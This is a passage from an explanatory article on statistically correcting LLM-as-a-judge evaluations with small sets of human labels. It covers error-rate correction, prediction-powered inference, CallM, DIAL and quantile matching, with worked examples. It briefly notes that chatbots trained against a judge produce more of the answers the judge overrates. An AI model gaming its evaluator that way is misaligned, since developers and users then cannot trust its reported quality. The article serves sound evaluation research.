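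People should label the top-scoring answers separately, because a random sample contains too few of them. Among 200 random answers, only about two will be in the judge's top 1 per cent, where most answers chosen by best-of-100 selection fall.

These labels must be new, because the judge will score too well on any labels the developer has already used to improve its prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge reached 80 per cent agreement with human labels on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41 per cent. Where questions have a correct answer, the labellers should also have an answer key, because answers that have become more persuasive to the judge may also be more persuasive to them.

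## Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

If a judge's errors follow a pattern, a developer can estimate that pattern from a few hundred human-labelled comparisons and remove its effect from the judge's verdicts on thousands of unlabelled ones. This works best for averages such as a model's win rate, because correcting an average only requires knowing the net effect of the errors. Correcting individual verdicts is harder and usually takes more labels.

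### Working back from the error rates

Suppose a judge reports that a new model beats a baseline in 70 per cent of comparisons. In a labelled sample, the judge recognised 90 per cent of the new model's true wins (its sensitivity, $q_1$) and 60 per cent of its true losses (its specificity, $q_0$). It therefore counts 40 per cent of true losses as wins. If the true win rate is $\theta$, the judge will report

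$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.7 + 0.6 - 1}{0.6 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.6$$

so the true win rate is 60 per cent. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add a margin of error.

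This judge overstates the new model's win rate when the true rate is below 80 per cent and understates it when the true rate is above that. At 80 per cent the errors cancel, because in every 100 comparisons the judge would miss 8 wins and wrongly count 8 other results as wins. It also halves the differences between models, because $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ is 0.5. Two models whose true win rates are 10 points apart will be only 5 points apart in its results. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ add up to 1, the judge gives the same win rate whatever the true rate is, and no correction can help.

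The same method works for ties or rating scales, using a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each human label. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that graded 1,000 papers on a six-point scale and overused the middle grades. It gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average, when the true number was 250. The correction brought the average down to 265, but the corrected figure varied about five times as much from run to run as the uncorrected one. A six-point scale needs many more labels than a win rate because the developer has to estimate every entry in the table.

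### The correction can cost more than it saves

A margin of error for the corrected win rate has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. With $n$ judge verdicts, $m_1$ labelled wins and $m_0$ labelled losses, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

In the example, with 10,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind, the 95 per cent margin is about 11 points either way. Collecting more verdicts barely narrows it, because that shrinks only the first term.

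If people had labelled 200 random comparisons, the developer could have counted the wins directly, with a margin of about 7 points. Using the judge made the estimate worse because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the error rates, not the win rate. It then divides by 0.5, which doubles any error.

Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate the judge must be to beat direct counting. If it is equally accurate on wins and losses and has unlimited comparisons to judge, it must be right at least 85.4 per cent of the time when the true win rate is 50 per cent, the most favourable case. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time beats direct counting for true win rates between 17 and 83 per cent.

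None of the seven judges tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena votes, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The shortfall on preference votes may be due as much to the votes as to the judges, because if people disagree often enough, even a judge that always sided with the majority would be less than 85.4 per cent accurate.

The correction removes bias. In simulations, the usual 95 per cent interval around the judge's raw figure almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini judge six models from 2023 on Chatbot Arena pairs, and used a random tenth of the human votes to correct the judge's results on the rest. Bias fell for all six models, but the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar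 strength.

Choosing which comparisons to label can narrow the intervals. If a judge is worse at recognising losses than wins, the developer should label more losses. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten wins and ten losses, then using the judge's error rates on those to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two. However, nobody knows which comparisons are losses until they are labelled, so this works mainly when a larger labelled collection already exists.

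### When the error rates come from different data

Error-rate correction is most useful when the labels come from an older or separate set, where counting the wins directly would give the win rate for that set rather than for the comparisons being judged. Suppose the new model wins 60 per cent of the comparisons being judged but won only 40 per cent of those in the labelled set. As long as the judge still correctly identifies 90 per cent of wins and 60 per cent of losses, the formula gives the right win rate, because it doesn't use the labelled set's win rate.

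The correction fails when the judge's error rates change. Suppose the new model writes polished answers, and the judge recognises only 40 per cent of its losses instead of 60. With a true win rate of 60 per cent, the judge now reports 78 per cent. If the developer corrects this figure using the old specificity, the result is 76 per cent, still 16 points too high.

For human preferences, the judge's error rates often change with the win rate. The MT-Bench votes showed that judges agree with people less often when two models are closely matched, so error rates measured on unevenly matched models will be too low for closely matched ones. Lee and colleagues' assumption is easier to defend when a judge marks answers right or wrong against a reference.

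If the judge's error rates differ between models, the correction can also make one of two equal models look better. Suppose models X and Y both truly win 60 per cent of their comparisons against a baseline, but the judge recognises 60 per cent of X's losses and 55 per cent of Y's. It reports win rates of 70 per cent for X and 72 per cent for Y. If the developer applies X's error rates to both, Y's corrected rate is 64 per cent. With 10,000 verdicts for each model, the margin of error on the difference is only about 2.5 points, because errors in the shared correction largely cancel out. The 4-point gap exceeds that margin, so the developer would wrongly announce a clear lead for Y.

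*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this kind of false lead when models are nearly tied. It recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and justifying any decision to use the same error rates for several models. It also suggests comparing $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$ between the two models. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction. An interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that they can, because a small labelled set could easily miss the five-point difference in specificity that misled the developer here.

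One remedy is to estimate error rates separately for, say, short and long answers, correct each group's estimate, and combine the results. Lee and colleagues leave this for future work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does something similar: it builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output. Dividing the outputs into more groups leaves fewer human labels for each.

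### Prediction-powered inference

If the labelled comparisons are a random sample of those being judged, the developer can use them more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average over many unlabelled comparisons and adds the average gap between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{judge}_i}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\text{human}_j - \text{judge}_j\right)}_{\text{labelled}}$$

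A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues adapted the method to model evaluation in *AutoEval Done Right* (2024).

Suppose a judge gives the new model a win rate of 70 per cent over 10,000 comparisons, and both the judge and people label another 200. They agree on 160 of these, or 80 per cent. In the other 40, the judge wrongly gave the new model a win in 29 and a loss in 11. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (11 − 29) / 200 = −0.09, so the corrected win rate is 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61, or 61 per cent.

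Most of the uncertainty comes from the gaps measured on the labelled items. Their variance is 0.20 − 0.09² ≈ 0.19, compared with 0.61 × 0.39 ≈ 0.24 for the human labels alone. After allowing for the small uncertainty in the judge's average, an estimate from 200 human labels plus the judge is about as precise as one from 243 human labels without it.

Giving the judge less weight improves on this. A weight $\lambda$ multiplies every judge verdict in the formula, both labelled and unlabelled, so the estimate remains unbiased. At $\lambda = 0$ the developer ignores the judge, and at $\lambda = 1$ uses the original formula. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels:

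$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{human}, \text{judge})}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(\text{judge})} = \frac{0.128}{1.02 \times 0.21} \approx 0.60$$

| Weight on the judge | Margin of error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels only) | ±6.8 points | 200 |
| 1 | ±6.1 points | 243 |
| 0.6 | ±5.6 points | 295 |

The judge can show whether the 200 labelled comparisons were unusually favourable to the new model. Suppose people preferred the new model in 63 per cent of these comparisons, while the judge preferred it in 72 per cent of them and 70 per cent of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample was probably a little easy for the new model, so the estimate should be lower than 63 per cent. Giving the judge's two-point difference full weight would lower the estimate by two points, but the judge is too noisy to justify that. The best weight lowers it by 1.2 points, to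 61.8 per cent.

This judge has nearly the same error rates as the one in the first example, where the margin was 11 points. The smaller margin depends on the labelled set being a random sample. If the true win rate were 40 per cent in the labelled set and 60 per cent in the judged comparisons, the first judge would overrate the new model by 20 points in the labelled set and 10 in the judged comparisons. With full weight on the judge, prediction-powered inference would give 70 − 20 = 50 per cent, while error-rate correction would still give the true rate of 60 per cent.

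### Results on Chatbot Arena votes

Boyeau and colleagues also extended the method to the Bradley-Terry model. They fit the models' scores to the human votes, add the judge's votes on unlabelled pairs with weight $\lambda$, and subtract its votes on the labelled pairs with the same weight. The subtraction removes the judge's average effect on the fit, including any preference for particular models.

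They tested this on 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes among 20 models, hiding most of the votes and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Adding the judge's labels made the remaining votes as informative as 20 to 25 per cent more votes would have been. With other judges, the gain was as high as 35 per cent. The estimated rankings were also closer to the ranking from all the votes. These modest gains are about what one would expect from judges that agree with individual votes 70 to 75 per cent of the time.

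Giving a poor judge a fixed weight of 1 can work worse than ignoring it. Boyeau and colleagues saw this when they ranked models that predict the effects of protein mutations. Choosing the weight from the data avoids the problem when there are enough labels, because a judge unrelated to the human labels gets a weight near zero. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) uses the same principle to decide whether a model meets a required standard. Its method adjusts how much it relies on the judge as labels arrive, and falls back on human data alone if the judge proves too inaccurate.

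### Why the saving rarely exceeds a factor of two

With optimal weighting and unlimited judge verdicts, the gain depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

In the 200-label example, the correlation $\rho$ is 0.57, so the gain can't exceed 1.49, however many comparisons the judge evaluates. To double the value of each label, $\rho$ would have to be 0.71.

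*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased correction can more than double the value of the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge would also answer 90 correctly. At best, the judge catches all 10 of the model's errors and wrongly rejects 10 correct answers. Half of its rejections are false alarms, so the correction multiplies the value of the labels by only 1.8. If the judge had made only two errors, both false alarms, the factor would have been 5.4.

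A developer evaluating a new frontier model will therefore find it hard to save labels, because the available judges may be weaker than the model. In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Dorner and colleagues more than halved the number of labels needed only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

The theorem applies most naturally to answers that are right or wrong. For preferences, human disagreement imposes a similar limit. In a close contest where the judge errs equally often in both directions, its correlation with single human votes is twice its agreement rate minus one, so a twofold gain requires about 85 per cent agreement. GPT-4 and the best later judges have reached roughly that level on MT-Bench with ties left out, but agreement is lower on pairs of closely matched models.

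Dorner and colleagues also show why developers need the correction even when a judge has a high agreement rate. A judge that agrees with people 80 per cent of the time may overrate one model and underrate another by up to 20 points each. Without further assumptions, the judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores are more than 40 points apart.

A weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose every model correctly answers all the yes-or-no questions that the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. The reversal is less complete with real models, but the order of the top ten changed considerably when Llama 3 70B supplied the answers to MMLU with 79 per cent accuracy.

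### CallM: correcting many biases at once

A corrected win rate doesn't show which verdicts were wrong, but anyone who uses a judge to choose between two answers, or to label preference pairs for training, needs better individual verdicts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats the judge's biases as errors in its stated probabilities. If a judge gives an 80 per cent probability that people will prefer the longer answer, but people prefer it only 65 per cent of the time, the judge's bias on such pairs is 15 percentage points.

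In the paper's definition, $f(X)$ is the judge's probability that a person prefers the first answer in comparison $X$, and $Y$ is 1 if the person does. A group $g$ is any set of comparisons, such as those in which the first answer is longer. The judge's bias on the group is

$$\text{bias}_g(f) = \max_{I}\left|\,\bar{Y}_{g,I} - \bar{f}_{g,I}\,\right|$$

where each $I$ is a band of probabilities, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and the bars mark averages over the group's comparisons whose judge probability falls in that band. Without the bands, opposite errors could cancel. A judge might say 90 per cent where the true figure is 75, and 30 per cent where it is 45. If both cases are equally common, its average error is zero, but its bias by this definition is 15 points.

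Under this definition, a judge that favours long answers as much as people do is not biased. The definition also doesn't show that length causes the error. If the judge overrates only answers with long introductions, it will appear biased towards long answers as a whole.

Ordinary calibration adjusts all the judge's probabilities with one curve, so it can't lower them for long answers and raise them for short ones. Multicalibration finds groups and probability bands with a systematic error, corrects them, and repeats until the remaining errors are small everywhere. CallM does this with an existing program, MCGrad, and leaves the judge itself unchanged. For each comparison, MCGrad receives the judge's stated probability and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, taken from a language model's embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), so it can find groups that nobody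 has named.

If the developer does name a group, the paper guarantees that

$$\text{bias}_g(f) \le \max_I \frac{\alpha\,\tau_g}{P(g(X)=1,\ f(X)\in I)}, \qquad \tau_g^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[g(X)\,f(X)\,(1-f(X))\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the error that the calibration still allows, and $\tau_g$ reflects the random variation in the group. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.02, the average of $f(1-f)$ in the group is 0.2, and the smallest band contains a quarter of the group. For a group that makes up 20 per cent of comparisons, the bias is at most 8 points. For one that makes up 1 per cent, the limit is 36 points, which is almost no protection. The guarantee also describes all comparisons of the kind being judged, and a finite set of labels can only approximate them.

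For unnamed groups, the limit has extra terms. The most important is the product of how much of the judge's error the numerical summary misses and how much of the group's membership it misses, so a group has some protection if either is small. For example, the summary may not reveal which company's model wrote an answer, but it may capture the chatty style that the judge overrates. The paper proves that the product term can't be removed in general.

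CallM can also change verdicts. Suppose the judge gave the first answer a 55 per cent chance and the corrected figure is 35 per cent. The verdict switches to the second answer and should then be right 65 per cent of the time instead of 35. The paper proves that overall accuracy rises if the gains from these switches exceed the remaining calibration error.

### What CallM's results show

The paper reports tests of CallM on five datasets, with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. Each test used four-fifths of the labelled pairs for calibration and the rest for checking. The table gives the remaining calibration error for position bias, with and without named groups. It also gives the accuracy and log loss without named groups.

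| Dataset | Labelled pairs | Position error | Position error, groups named | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 69% | 0.57 |
| Chatbot Arena | 53,800 | 3.7% | 2.5% | 68% | 0.60 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 10,200 | 5.4% | 3.7% | 67% | 0.61 |
| RewardBench | about 3,000 | 6.9% | 4.7% | 93% | 0.21 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 13.4% | 12.5% | 81% | 0.41 |

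Correction raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 points on average and reduced its log loss by about 24 per cent. It reduced the median error for position bias by about 64 per cent, for length bias by 60 per cent and for the judge's preference for its own model family by 46 per cent. Naming the groups reduced the error for length bias by about another third.

CallM had an advantage over the five baselines, which include the raw judge and averaging over both answer orders, because none of them uses human labels. The paper also compared it with calibration methods that used the same labels but applied a single correction to every comparison. CallM had a lower error in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

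The method is meant to save labels, but it still uses hundreds or thousands of them. The error rises steadily as the datasets get smaller, although some of this rise is noise, since a small test set increases the measured error even for a well-calibrated judge. The paper reports no strong evidence of remaining miscalibration in 12 of the 14 combinations, but its threshold for strong evidence is a p-value of about 0.00001. With 709 pairs, a sizeable bias could go undetected at that threshold.

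The result on RewardBench may also overstate how well CallM judges answers. A program that receives a summary of both answers and thousands of labels could learn to recognise the human-written references in the maths pairs, which would raise its accuracy without making it a better judge of maths. CallM is in effect a small reward model added to an LLM judge, and like other reward models it should be tested on labels from a source it hasn't trained on.

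### DIAL: combining many judges with a few votes

A developer with few human labels but several judges can use the judges' shared opinions as a starting point. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimate a human preference score for each model or answer in a set, using many LLM verdicts and a few human votes. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three human-preference benchmarks, showing each judge the answers in both orders.

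DIAL first removes order effects by fitting each judge's verdicts with the Bradley-Terry model that includes an order term, then keeping only the quality scores. Showing every pair in both orders is the simplest way to separate order effects from quality, but some sets of single-order comparisons also work. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, and picks the first answer each time. No set of quality scores could put A above B, B above C, and C above A, so the pattern must come from order or chance.

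Next, DIAL summarises the judges' ratings as one set of scores for their consensus and a few others for the main ways in which they disagree, such as how highly they rate detailed answers. It then uses the human votes to find the weighted combination of these sets that best matches people's preferences. With 20 models, using human votes alone would mean estimating 19 separate scores. DIAL only has to estimate three weights from the votes if it uses the consensus and two patterns of disagreement.

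Cai and colleagues calculate when this shortcut helps. If $N$ is the number of models, $d$ the number of weights and $n$ the number of human votes, the expected excess log loss per comparison is roughly

$$\text{human votes only: } \frac{N-1}{2n}, \qquad \text{with the judges: } \Delta + \frac{d}{2n}$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss that remains because no combination of the judges' views matches people exactly. With 20 models, three weights and 200 votes, human votes alone have an excess loss of 0.0475, and the judges help if $\Delta$ is below 0.04. With 2,000 votes they help only if it is below 0.004. The judges' shared mistakes therefore matter more as human votes accumulate.

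For this reason, DIAL's adaptive version fits the human votes and LLM verdicts together, without forcing the human scores to fit a fixed summary. It sets the relative weight of the votes and verdicts by checking how well the result predicts held-out human votes.

Cai and colleagues report that, with few human labels, DIAL produced rankings close to the human ones, including when human votes alone gave unstable or infinite scores. A score can be infinite when, for example, a model wins all of its few comparisons, because its estimated Bradley-Terry strength then has no upper limit. The adaptive version helped most when the LLM verdicts were scarce or matched human votes poorly.

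The 21 judges' scores may not be independent. If all of the judges score Markdown higher than people do, the consensus will too, and the patterns of disagreement among them may offer no way to remove that bias. Only the human votes can reveal it, and a small number of votes may not be enough. DIAL also estimates one pooled set of human scores, so it can hide differences between groups like those in PRISM.

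### Matching a judge's scores to a human scale

A judge that rates single answers may use the scale differently from people, for instance by giving far too many top marks. Quantile matching replaces each judge score with the human score at the same position in the distribution. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use the rule

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

where $F_J(j)$ is the share of answers to which the judge gives $j$ or less, and $F_H^{-1}$ finds the lowest human score that covers the same share.

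| Score | Share of human ratings | Share of judge ratings | Judge's score becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | – |
| 2 | 15% | 5% | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 3 |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 5 |

In this invented example, the judge gives 4 or less to half of the answers, and people give 3 or less to half, so the judge's 4 becomes a 3. The judge's average falls from 4.25 to 3.75, closer to the human average of 3.45. It is still too high because the judge gave half of the answers a 5, and the rule can't separate out the ones people would have given a 4. If the judge supplies a probability for each score, the method can use the probabilities instead and lose less information.

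Subasic and colleagues compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets, including HelpSteer2, with GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models as judges. Fourteen of the methods significantly improved on the raw scores. Quantile matching had the best overall rank and came closest to the distribution of human scores. The close match is partly by design, because the method directly minimises the distance the researchers used to compare distributions. Calibration also narrowed the gap in error between the small and large judges.

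Quantile matching didn't make the judges better at telling good answers from bad ones. The median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after calibration. The method can't reverse the order of two answers, though it can give them the same score. It is useful when the score itself matters, as when a company publishes only answers rated 4 or higher, but it won't improve best-of-N selection.

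A matching distribution can also give false confidence. Quantile matching would make the distribution of a judge's scores resemble the human one even if the judge assigned them at random. The formula needs only the two separate distributions, but the developer also needs some answers rated by both a human and the judge to check that high scores go to good answers.

### Which method, and which labels

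| Method | What it corrects | Human labels | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | A win rate or pass rate | About 200 may still leave a margin of 10 points | The judge's error rates are the same on both sets |
| Prediction-powered inference | An average or a set of model scores | Any number, typically worth 1.2 to 2 times as many | The labelled cases are a random sample of those judged |
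| CallM | The probability and verdict for each pair | Tested with about 600 to 59,000 | The judge errs in the same way on similar pairs |
| DIAL | Scores for a set of models or answers | Few, plus many verdicts from several judges | The judges' views can be combined to resemble people's |
| Quantile matching | The scale of single ratings | Enough to estimate the share of each score | Both score distributions come from the same kind of answers |

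The simplest way to estimate a new win rate is to draw a random sample from the comparisons the judge will decide, have people label it, and use prediction-powered inference with an optimised weight. Error-rate correction is the better choice when the only labels come from a set with a different win rate and there is good reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed.

Developers often label hard cases first because they learn more about the judge from them, but this distorts the correction. Suppose 80 per cent of comparisons are easy, with an average gap (human score minus judge score) of −0.02, and 20 per cent are hard, with an average gap of −0.37. The overall gap is −0.09. If half of the labelled comparisons are hard, their average gap is −0.195, and the correction lowers a judge average of 70 per cent to 50.5 per cent instead of 61. The developer can fix this by weighting the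 easy and hard gaps by their true shares, provided someone recorded how the labelled comparisons were chosen. Boyeau and colleagues derive a version of their method for samples like this.

Weighting can't make up for cases missing from the labelled sample. A correction based on last year's models may fail on a new one, and a chatbot trained against a judge will produce more of the answers that the judge overrates. The developer then needs human labels for the new answers. A hundred labels are too few to detect a change of a few points, but enough to show a fall in specificity from 60 to 40 per cent if a reasonable share of them are losses.
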